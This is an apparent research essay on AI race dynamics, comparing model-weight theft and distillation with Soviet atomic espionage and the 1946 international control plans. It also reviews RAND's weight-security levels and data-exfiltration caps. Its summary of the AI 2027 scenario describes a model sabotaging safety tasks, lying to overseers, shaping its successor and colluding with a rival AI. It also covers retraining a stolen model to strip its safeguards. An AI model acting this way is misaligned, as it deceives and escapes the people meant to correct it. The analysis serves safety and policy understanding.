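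Nearly four years before that arrest, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) had considered how much American knowledge would help a rival. Their *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after the officials who chaired the two groups behind it. In its final part, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they explained that theoretical knowledge rules out approaches that don't work, settles some features of the design, and lets a country take several steps at once. They thought this knowledge might save a rival a year or so, or perhaps no significant time. Either way, the rival would still need a major programme lasting many years.

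Later estimates of the time espionage saved are close to that. Burr, relying on Holloway's research, gives a year or two. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* reports a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. These estimates probably draw on one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They are more credible because people with opposite motives gave similar answers. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) reports that the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who had reason to play down the spies, told its author they had saved one or two years at most. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, had less reason to flatter Soviet science, and he said between one and two years, according to Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a 1950 newspaper report.

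Stolen information helped Soviet scientists avoid false trails, but it saved no more time than this because they still had to answer many questions themselves and produce all the materials and equipment. Flerov listed the conventional explosives, the reactors and the plutonium, and the Soviets first had to mine uranium, some of it in Czechoslovakia and Saxony. Weapons and Warfare, an anonymous history site and so a weak source, states that trouble with the plutonium reactor delayed the test by eighteen months. If that is right, this one problem delayed the Soviets by about as long as all their spying had saved them.

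Secrecy made the stolen material harder to use. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, could not tell his colleagues where it came from. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) describes how he would propose promising lines of research at meetings and let his colleagues do the work independently. After several years of intelligence reports, Soviet leaders were well informed about the Manhattan Project by the time of the first American test, but they felt no urgency. Stalin ordered a crash programme only in August 1945, after the United States had bombed Hiroshima. Karnofsky's warning that impressive results can spur rivals fits this case well.

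Despite Soviet espionage, the United States kept a lead of 49 months, measured from its first atomic test to the Soviet Union's. If espionage saved the Soviets one to two years, the lead would otherwise have been 61 to 73 months, so the theft shortened it by between a fifth and a third.

### The plan for international control

In 1944, before the bomb existed, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and then Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start talks on controlling it. Neither took his advice. Serious work on a plan began in January 1946, when the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission and the US State Department asked for proposals to submit to it.

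Barnard and colleagues first tried to design a system in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check, but they concluded unanimously that it could not work. Peaceful and military atomic programmes follow the same steps for much of the way, so a country could keep to the rules for years and still be close to a bomb. Inspectors would have to know as much as the people they were inspecting, because they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. A single plant of one type would need 300 inspectors, and it would be hard to recruit able people for a career of auditing and suspicion. Any country that suspected another of cheating would also have a strong motive to cheat.

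The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from countries. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium mines, the refineries and the plants that made bomb material, and would do its own research so that nobody could outpace it. This would make inspection much simpler, because a country running such a plant for itself would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries. If one country seized those on its soil, the others would have a clear warning and could fall back on the plants on their own soil. The scheme depended on the fact that no chain reaction could start without uranium. If common materials such as clay or iron had also worked, the consultants wrote, protection would have been vastly more difficult.

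The United States would have had to give up its monopoly in stages, beginning with information. In its covering letter, Dean Acheson's committee estimated that the information the country would have to reveal just to negotiate might shorten a rival's five-year programme by as much as a year. So an honest attempt at an agreement could have reduced the American lead by nearly as much as Fuchs did.

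Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it tougher. His speech of 14 June 1946, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and insisted that no country should be able to veto it. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the plan also now began with a survey of Soviet resources, which would have exposed Soviet secrets before the United States gave up anything comparable. The Americans could then have abandoned the process without losing much. Five days after the speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded by proposing to ban the bomb first.

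| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous work | The Authority owns and runs it | The Authority owns or manages it, with more left to private industry | Stays with countries, which promise not to make bombs |
| A country that cheats | Others get early warning and can respond | Swift punishment, with no veto | Penalties under its own law, and Security Council action subject to veto |
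| American bombs | Given up at a later stage, with no date set | Disposed of once controls and punishments are in place | Destroyed within three months |

The two governments disagreed most sharply about who should disarm first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspection and stopped work on a bomb while the Americans still had bombs of their own. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs with no reliable way of knowing what the Soviets were building.

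The Soviet position on inspection did shift. In July Gromyko said the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated, according to *Atomic Energy Control*, a press report of the time held by Papers Past. By November Stalin had approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Holloway uses Stalin's papers to describe this change in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, but cautions that it doesn't mean Stalin thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

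Much of the argument was about the veto. Baruch reasoned that a country which seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, too soon for a long debate about punishing it. Gromyko objected that removing the veto amounted to rewriting the UN Charter. The Commission voted on 30 December 1946, and a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), records ten votes for the American-backed report and two abstentions, by the Soviet Union and Poland. Being so outnumbered may explain why Moscow wanted to keep its veto, which it could use to stop the plan in the Security Council. Yet the veto may have mattered little. As Zaidi and Dafoe point out, the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, which a veto would not have removed.

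The plan would probably have failed even without Baruch's changes. Stalin's crash programme was ten months old when Baruch spoke, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. By the middle of 1946 the American administration had also lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda. In RAND's game, a country holds back only if it expects its rival to do the same, and by then neither government expected that. We cannot know whether Bohr's earlier approach would have gone better.

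### Four years of monopoly

The United States did not go to war to stop the Soviet project, and it kept making bombs while it negotiated. Zaidi and Dafoe put its arsenal at fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949.

The monopoly didn't win many concessions either. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, had expected the bomb to strengthen his position with the Soviets. When it didn't, he supported a cooperative approach. In an interview, Holloway explains that Stalin saw Hiroshima as an attempt to intimidate him and became more difficult in order to show that it had failed.

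The Americans did learn to detect foreign tests. The Army Air Force was given that task in September 1947, and an interim network was running routinely by the spring of 1949, only months before the first Soviet test. On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris from that test on its filters. The network's 111 earlier alerts had all had natural causes. This form of verification, unlike anything in Baruch's plan, required no Soviet consent, but it could only reveal a bomb that already existed.

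Losing the monopoly sped up the race. The test helped prompt a 1950 government paper calling for massive military spending, and the United States went on to test a hydrogen bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union followed in 1955. Burr adds that having the atomic bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South.

This history is discouraging for the case for speed. The United States built the bomb first and was the only country to have it for four years, far longer than the two to nine months' lead that Greenblatt gives a leading AI company acting by itself. It still failed to prevent a Soviet bomb or secure an agreement on control. However, it had less reason to try everything than a careful AI developer would, because it could tolerate a Soviet bomb, even if unwillingly.

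### How far the comparison with AI holds

The political lessons of the atomic bomb apply best to AI. An AI developer can overestimate a rival as easily as the Allies did, particularly when the rival keeps its best systems to itself. Any agreement must also settle who gives up what first. Much the same work leads to both useful and dangerous AI products, and this same problem made simple inspection unworkable for atomic energy in 1946.

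Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) notes that a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency was set up in 1957 with partial measures against the spread of weapons, and suggests that targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. It may well be, but partial measures left several countries with nuclear weapons, and a similar gap in an AI agreement could be enough to allow a catastrophe.

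The comparison with AI is most misleading on theft. Fuchs could pass on what he knew about plutonium but not the plutonium itself, whereas software can be copied perfectly. A thief with enough compute to run a stolen AI model would not need anything like the years that Soviet engineers spent on reactors. Theft shortened the American lead by a fifth to a third in the 1940s, but it could eliminate nearly all of a lead in AI.

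Compute is AI's closest equivalent to uranium, so modern inspection proposals rely on it, but it is less convenient to control. Zaidi and Dafoe judged that governments could control the nuclear supply chain with relatively little disruption to industry, while AI was already in use throughout the economy.

In 1946 the American government owned the bombs and the plants, so it could offer them to the United Nations. Private firms lead in AI, so a government making a similar offer would first have to place binding limits on its own companies. The bombing of Hiroshima persuaded the public of the danger of atomic weapons, though it also persuaded Stalin to build one. The danger from AI is harder to see in advance, and a government might have to act without a comparable event to persuade the public.

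The largest difference between the bomb and AGI is that a nuclear weapon, though it can go off by accident, has no goals and does not resist the people who own it. Once both superpowers had the bomb, each could deter the other, because each had a government that could decide not to use it. A threat of retaliation does not restrain a system that its own developer cannot control. Zaidi and Dafoe add that more nuclear weapons are of little use to a country that can already strike back after an attack. They saw no such plateau for AI, so a developer may never feel secure enough to stop.

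## A stolen model in the AI 2027 scenario, and the security that would stop it

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how superintelligence might arrive, in which China steals the weights of a leading American model. They offered it as a forecast, informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

AI 2027 came out in April 2025, and its authors have since added notes about the dates. Their forecast had 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were already somewhat later. In July 2025 they moved their median date for an AI that can do all the coding of a leading company's best engineer to a year and a half later, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In December they corrected a wrongly drawn graph of expected progress. These notes don't change the account of the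 theft. The scenario puts the theft in February 2027, so events have not yet tested it, and the order of events is more useful than their dates.

### The theft of Agent-2

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its American competitors. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is about six months behind in mid-2026 and short of compute, since China has only about 12% of the world's AI compute. OpenBrain uses its best models mainly to speed up its own research. By January 2027 it has Agent-2, which triples the rate at which OpenBrain improves its training methods. OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2 publicly but deploys thousands of copies internally.

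Chinese intelligence expects only one chance to steal OpenBrain's weights, because the company will notice a theft and tighten its security. China could take the earlier Agent-1, but it waits for a better model, at the risk that it will no longer be able to get in. In February, its agents copy Agent-2 in under two hours with help from someone who has legitimate access. A monitoring program detects the unusual traffic too late to prevent the theft.

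In response to the theft, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little immediate damage because China already has 40% of its AI compute at a site cut off from outside networks. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. The US government also requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. Some foreigners and people with suspect politics lose their positions. So do some employees who sympathise with AI safety, because officials fear they will leak information, and this leaves OpenBrain with fewer of the people most likely to insist on caution.

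In *Security Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement by one of the scenario's authors, China stays about six months behind until the theft. By August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind. The lead has shrunk by two thirds, whereas Soviet spying in the 1940s cut the American lead by a fifth to a third.

Each month of the lead also comes to represent more research. By August, AI is speeding up OpenBrain's research into training methods 25-fold and DeepCent's tenfold. At OpenBrain's rate, two months of research covers about four years of work at the old pace, so the two companies' systems may be further apart than they were when the lead was six months. Safety work doesn't necessarily speed up as much. In the scenario, people need several days to check what Agent-3, the next model, does in one day.

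The calculation in the first section assumed that a thief takes the finished superintelligent system. In this scenario, the thief takes a research tool and uses it to build later systems sooner, which shortens the lead, L. A developer that plans to secure only its final system would therefore start too late.

### The two endings

In September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. The safety team suspects that Agent-4 is working against them. When they add random noise to copies of the model, the copies do better on some safety tasks, as if the model had been using part of its ability to sabotage those tasks. Somebody leaks the team's memo to the press, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using the model. Those who want to keep using it argue that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only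 two months behind.

*AI 2027* has two endings, which split at this decision. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, which remove the warning signs but not the problem, and Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. In November DeepCent is three months behind, and China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that they shouldn't stop while they are winning, and he agrees. The American and Chinese systems later make a deal with each other and hide it behind a sham peace treaty. In 2030 the AI they designed together kills almost everyone.

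In the slowdown ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, proves that Agent-4 has been lying, and shuts it down. It then trains Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, so DeepCent has caught up by December. In January 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-2, whose reasoning is also readable and which, in the story, is truly safe.

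OpenBrain fails the test S < L because the safety work takes about three months and its lead is two. It recovers because the President uses emergency powers to shut down five other American companies' AGI projects and sell OpenBrain most of their compute. OpenBrain then has half of the world's AI compute, five times as much as DeepCent, and much better security now prevents another theft. If OpenBrain had still been six months ahead, the safety work would have fitted within its lead.

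DeepCent's system remains unsafe in this ending too. The American superintelligence offers it a share of the resources of space in return for its cooperation, and the two countries replace their chips under a treaty that both systems help to enforce. The good outcome depends on researchers finding a working safety method within about three months, and on an unsafe superintelligence choosing a deal over a fight. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they don't endorse many of the choices in either branch, although they think slowing down was better than racing. They wrote the slowdown branch by starting from the same point and asking what would most likely leave humans in control.

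In both endings, the theft does much of its damage because it is used as an argument against stopping. This fits the 2013 model when it is extended to theft, where a leader takes fewer precautions if it believes its lead has shrunk.

### What a thief gets and still lacks

A model's weights are the most immediately useful thing to steal. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focuses on them because they combine the results of a developer's spending on data, compute and research. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while RAND put the cost of running such models at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). A thief also needs compute and the model's architecture (the plan of how its parts connect), but may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. Outsiders have already obtained the weights of at least one model that was among the most capable of its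 time, and nobody can reverse such a leak.

A thief can also steal training methods, which Dean calls algorithmic secrets. These are much harder to protect because they are so small. Dean counts a month's secrets as secure only if no more than one of their ten most important kilobytes leaks. A kilobyte is about a paragraph of text, which an employee can remember. Two terabytes of weights are two billion times as large as a kilobyte, although Dean gives the ratio as about a million.

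Dean estimated that about 1,000 people at the leading American company had access to such secrets at the end of 2024. He assumed that about five of them were passing information to China, which is close to the proportion of spies among the Manhattan Project's most important staff.

Stolen methods help with every later model, so they keep their value longer than weights do. But they are of little use to a country that can't train a large model of its own. In the scenario, Russia regularly steals methods from American companies but gains little because it has no comparable project. China can use them to keep catching up after it can no longer steal the weights. Until August, one spy keeps sending Beijing OpenBrain's methods, including the design of Agent-3 and plans for Agent-4.

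Some of a company's knowledge exists only in its staff, such as good researchers' sense of which experiments are worth running and how to interpret the results. This is hard to write down, so a rival may have to hire or coerce the researchers to get it. This knowledge is valuable for as long as people direct the research. By June 2027 in the scenario, most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute much, though its best researchers still can.

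Besides escaping the developer's monitoring, a thief can remove the safeguards built into the model. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its weights, and anyone with a copy can adjust them further to undo that training. In the scenario, Agent-3-mini, a cheaper public model, resists misuse well on OpenBrain's servers. But when an outside evaluator retrains it on public information about biological weapons, it becomes frighteningly good at advising amateurs on such weapons.

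The thief's copy can be more dangerous than the original even if its safeguards are left in place. Any hidden fault in the original is also in the copy, where the developer can't repair it, and the thief may have fewer people who can find it. In the scenario, DeepCent has less expertise than OpenBrain in making powerful AI safe, and it chooses a safety method that merely sounds plausible to everyone in the room.

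DeepCent's greatest difficulty after the theft is compute. It has about half as much as OpenBrain, and its chips are worse on average and of several types that don't work together easily. Agent-2 helps its engineers with the software, and within a month or so DeepCent is using its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs. It still has too few chips, which is the main reason it is moving at only half OpenBrain's pace in August.

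It also lacks the next model. OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day, so the stolen copy is soon out of date, and by March the company has Agent-3. Compute and newer models protect a leader from a rival that wants to overtake it. They protect less against a small group that wants to do harm with one copy, because running one copy takes far less compute than running the hundreds of thousands that OpenBrain uses for research.

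### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should keep out. Dean's summary adds the resources that RAND gives each group of attackers:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources | Some of what it requires |
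|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Up to $1,000 and several days | Access controls and regular software updates |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Up to $10,000 and several weeks | Weights kept only on servers, and outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Up to $1 million, several months and about 10 people | Tight limits on access to weights, and two independent layers of security |
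| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Up to $10 million, a year and about 100 people | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, and four layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion, several years and about 1,000 people | Weights on a completely isolated network, and eight layers |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. A developer can't make up for a weakness in one place by spending more in another, because an attacker needs only one way in. A company with excellent network defences can still lose its weights through a bribed employee or a forgotten copy.

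The lower levels consist mainly of good ordinary practice. RAND thought companies could take most of its urgent steps, such as keeping all copies of a model on a few monitored systems and letting fewer people reach them, within about a year. Level 4 would reduce productivity and convenience much more. At level 5, staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical fault. In 2024, RAND judged level 5 impossible at the time. It warned that the measures needed against the strongest attackers might take about five years to develop, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

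The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed sharply about the highest levels. Some thought level 3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. Such disagreements are to be expected when the best evidence is secret. RAND thought its assessment might well understate the threat, because states have methods that outsiders discover only years later.

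Dean counts a developer as reaching a security level if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt to steal its weights within two months. If ten such attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would still be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

By this standard, Dean placed OpenAI and Anthropic at about level 2 at the end of 2024, mainly because he assumed that around 1,000 employees at such a company worked with the weights. He thought Google might be at level 3. These outsider's estimates don't establish where the companies stand at the end of 2026. Dean expected the leading American company to reach level 3 in 2026, but even if it has, level 3 is not meant to stop the kind of state operation that steals Agent-2.

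He also polled people at AI security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 agreed that a state would probably steal a leading American model's weights before 2030. Seventeen agreed that no company would reach level 5 without strong legal pressure or incentives and government help. Only six thought a government could get a whole AI project to level 5 in under six months, even if it made this its top defence priority and spent more than $100 billion. People who go to such workshops are probably more worried than most security specialists, so the first result in particular may be too pessimistic.

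Ten participants in a January 2025 poll gave a large American computing cluster a 41.5% chance of meeting level 5 before 2028. In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain gets from level 3 to level 5 in about a year, much faster than RAND's five years, after the theft has alarmed the government and with superhuman AI doing much of the work. OpenBrain would therefore have to rely for its security on the same AI systems it was trying to secure.

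### A cap on outgoing data

Leading models are very large files, and defenders can take advantage of this by limiting how fast data leaves the building. Suppose a model's weights take up five terabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, which carries 125 million bytes a second, copying them takes

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{12}}{1.25 \times 10^{8}} = 40{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 11 hours. If the data centre lets out only one megabyte a second in total, it takes five million seconds, or about 58 days. The thief must then go unnoticed for almost two months instead of overnight.

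After the theft, OpenBrain similarly closes many of its fast outside connections, so that a similar theft of Agent-3, which is about ten terabytes, would take more than three months. That implies an average outflow of no more than about 1.3 megabytes a second.

Some of RAND's experts thought such caps extremely useful and compatible with nearly all legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. How much a cap interferes probably depends on what the data centre does. One megabyte a second is around 170,000 English words, which is plenty for a research group reading results but may be too little for a service with hundreds of millions of users, especially if it also produces images and video. RAND's level 4 therefore isolates the stored weights and enforces the limit in hardware, because an attacker who controls the software could lift a limit set in software.

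A cap also protects small files less than large ones. Dean expected the leading models to grow to ten terabytes by April 2027 and then shrink to five by December as training became more efficient. The smaller size would halve the time a thief needs under the same cap. Training methods take up so little space that a thief could send them out at once despite the cap. A cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a storage device, or prevent distillation, which needs only the answers that the model gives to ordinary users.

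In the example from the first section, the careful developer was four months short because a thief could have a stolen copy running in month two. If the model is five terabytes, capping outgoing data at one megabyte a second would delay the thief by less than two months. To delay the thief by all four, the developer would have to keep the cap below about half a megabyte a second and be sure that the thief had no other way to get the weights out.

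### What security costs in speed

Security slows a developer down, which matters to one that is counting on its lead. After Agent-2 is stolen, OpenBrain could close every fast connection out of its data centres, but the data centres used for training have to exchange weights with each other quickly. Slowing these links would hold up its research too much, so OpenBrain keeps them open with more monitoring and an extra layer of encryption, accepting some risk of another theft in order to stay ahead.

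There is some evidence that real companies face the same choice. Mills (2026), in the Axios news article *AI employees sound alarm*, reported that an Anthropic spokesperson had mentioned delays to the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The article doesn't give the length of the delays, so we can't tell how much of its lead the company gave up. But it suggests that at least one leading developer will sometimes put security before speed.

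Such a delay can be worthwhile even for a developer in a race. Suppose the developer in the earlier example delays training by two months to improve its defences, which cuts its lead from nine months to seven. If the new defences keep the thief out for five months longer, A rises from two months to seven, and the six months of safety work now fit. If the defences don't work, the developer has lost two months with no benefit.

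However, Dean expected American companies to stay at about level 2 until 2026 because they gained more from letting many employees work with the weights. He thought they would improve security only when their models became good enough at AI research for a lead to compound. This account of commercial motives is plausible, but it means that security improves only when a theft is already worth a great deal.

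Secrecy can also make safety work take longer. OpenBrain limits full knowledge of Agent-2 to a small group that includes 200 of its researchers, only ten of whom work on alignment (giving an AI the intended goals). In the slowdown ending, the company brings in outside specialists, which multiplies its expertise by five and helps it expose Agent-4. A developer that excludes such people to prevent leaks may protect its weights better but find it harder to tell whether the model is safe to use.

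### Whether theft could calm a race

Arguably, a race would be less dangerous if models were easy to steal, and tight security could make it worse. A country that can't see its rival's best system may assume the worst and speed up. If each country can obtain the other's models, both know roughly how they compare. A developer also has less reason to rush for an advantage that its rival can copy within weeks.

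Some of the models described earlier support this argument, because in them a country that can copy the winner loses less by coming second. A stolen AI model is also of limited use to a country with very little compute, so not every theft would add a serious competitor.

But stealing a model is very different from counting a rival's missiles, because the thief gets the weapon as well as the information. The stolen model then speeds up the thief's own research. Suppose a leader believes a rival with the stolen model could reach superintelligence in 6 to 60 months. A cautious leader has to plan for 6. If the rival first had to spend at least a year building an equally good model, the leader could plan for 18. Even if the rival is in fact years away, the theft has taken away 12 months that the leader could have used for safety work or negotiation.

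Theft would have a calming effect only if both countries also kept stealing successfully. In *AI 2027*, China steals one model, after which both sides tighten their security and know less about each other's later systems. The theft speeds up DeepCent's research but gives neither government lasting knowledge of what the other has. This pattern seems likely, since a company that discovers a theft has a strong reason to prevent another.

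Governments could try to get the information without theft by letting each other inspect or test their models. They would need a way to verify that a rival was presenting its best system and had not tampered with the test. In the slowdown ending, American diplomats warn that China's newest model is probably unsafe and offer to prove it if they can examine the weights. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. They agree instead to run American-designed tests on their own computers, and the model passes, but it has been running security at those data centres and may have sabotaged the results.

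## Copying a model through its answers, 2024 to 2026

In *AI 2027*, China needs an insider to copy Agent-2's weights and expects only one chance. American companies and agencies say that Chinese developers used an easier method from 2024 to 2026, copying abilities from leading models by opening accounts and asking the models questions.

### How answers become training data

Google researchers introduced distillation in 2015 as a way to train a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to each possible answer. Customers of a model such as Anthropic's Claude don't see those probabilities, so a rival uses the written answers instead. The rival sends the teacher many prompts in a field where the teacher is strong, discards the poor answers and trains its own model to predict the good ones word by word. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are the most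 useful, because the student learns the steps as well as the result. A rival can also ask the teacher to write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts.

Developers routinely distil their own models. Helen Toner (2026), who heads a Georgetown University research centre and once sat on OpenAI's board, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that Google's cheap Gemini Flash models come from distilling larger Gemini models. Academics also distil other people's models, usually without objection. The leading American companies forbid customers to build competing models from their answers. A customer who does so has broken a contract, but it is less clear that the customer has stolen a trade secret. Some distillation between competitors is plainly lawful. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* describes how Thinking Machines, an American company, trained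 its Inkling model partly on text from Kimi K2.5, an open model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Distillation transfers some abilities better than others. The scores below come from *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The teacher is R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the students are versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Size is the number of weights a model uses for each word or part of a word.

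| Model | Size | Maths problems (MATH) | Competition maths (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

A student model a fifth of the teacher's size nearly matches the teacher on ordinary maths problems but scores almost a third lower in science. A rival that tests its copy only on the skills it copied may therefore overestimate the copy's overall ability.

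A rival that copies a model through its answers doesn't get the weights, so it must already have a decent model of its own to train. It also doesn't learn how the original developer produced the skill, and it has to collect new answers when a better model comes out. The safety work probably doesn't transfer well, since a rival chooses its prompts to collect abilities. Anthropic argued in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If so, distillation saves an unsafe developer time on building abilities but not on safety work, which it was already inclined to skip.

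### The accusations

DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and OpenAI accused it of extracting normally hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* by Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on the open model Olmo 3. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

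The same month, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Anthropic caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

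Anthropic then reported a larger campaign in a letter of 10 June to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee. Freifeld (2026) described the letter for Reuters in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. According to Anthropic, operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The operators targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, the ability to work through long tasks independently, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

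In September the American government made its most detailed accusation, in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development work. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation.

Some details of this advisory are hard to accept. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. DeepSeek later updated both of its models, which may explain some of the discrepancy. The agencies also wrote that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Lambert, in *How distillation is used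 today*, thought the timing meant that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3.

These problems cast little doubt on the copying itself, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported, but they are a reason to be careful with the phrase "critical core". The agencies inferred it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are much better evidence of how hard the companies behind them tried than of how much they gained.

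### China's replies, and its own secrets

Alibaba had not publicly answered Anthropic's accusation by July, according to People Matters. Before the two countries' presidents met in May, the Chinese Embassy in Washington denied American accusations of copying, TechRadar reported. After American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, China's commerce ministry said there was no actual evidence, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by Georgetown's research centre CSET. The ministry added that Chinese models come out very soon after American ones, and that American companies distil Chinese models too. In response to the September advisory, it called distillation a common and neutral practice and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S.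 groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also said China was still willing to hold talks on AI.

The timing argument is weak, because a company that can redirect its questions to a new model within a day can also follow that model closely. The complaint of a double standard is fairer, as the Thinking Machines case suggests, although Moonshot had made its model open and Anthropic had not.

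Meanwhile, China has begun to protect its own models. In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed permission to travel abroad. In July, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models and toughening penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

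China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies in October. The controls would cover transferring a model to servers abroad, but *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that they would exempt foreign customers who use the model through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets a customer's software send prompts directly). So the proposal would not restrict the route that the American companies complain about. China presumably wants its companies to have foreign customers for the same reasons that American companies want them.

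### How much of a lead it takes

Epoch AI made one of the more careful attempts to estimate how much compute distillation saves. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.AI) combined, so Epoch asked whether distillation could make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Olmo 3, whose training included some distillation, beat comparable open models while using a sixth of the data. OpenAI's "mini" models are plausibly several times smaller than the models they came from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch tentatively guessed from such evidence that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

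In his February post, Lambert estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the set of worked answers used to train Olmo 3. He thought such amounts could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make almost no difference. At the number of tokens per exchange that Lambert assumed for MiniMax and Moonshot, the Alibaba campaign would come to roughly 290 to 720 billion tokens. Volume is a crude measure of how much a campaign helped, because answers from a strong teacher sometimes make a student worse, and finding out which ones help is a research problem.

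He also doubts that anyone could easily express the benefit in months, and he expects it to shrink. Developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from those that succeed. The model has to make these attempts itself, so another model's answers can't replace them. Distillation helps most at the start, when a developer moves into a field where it has little data.

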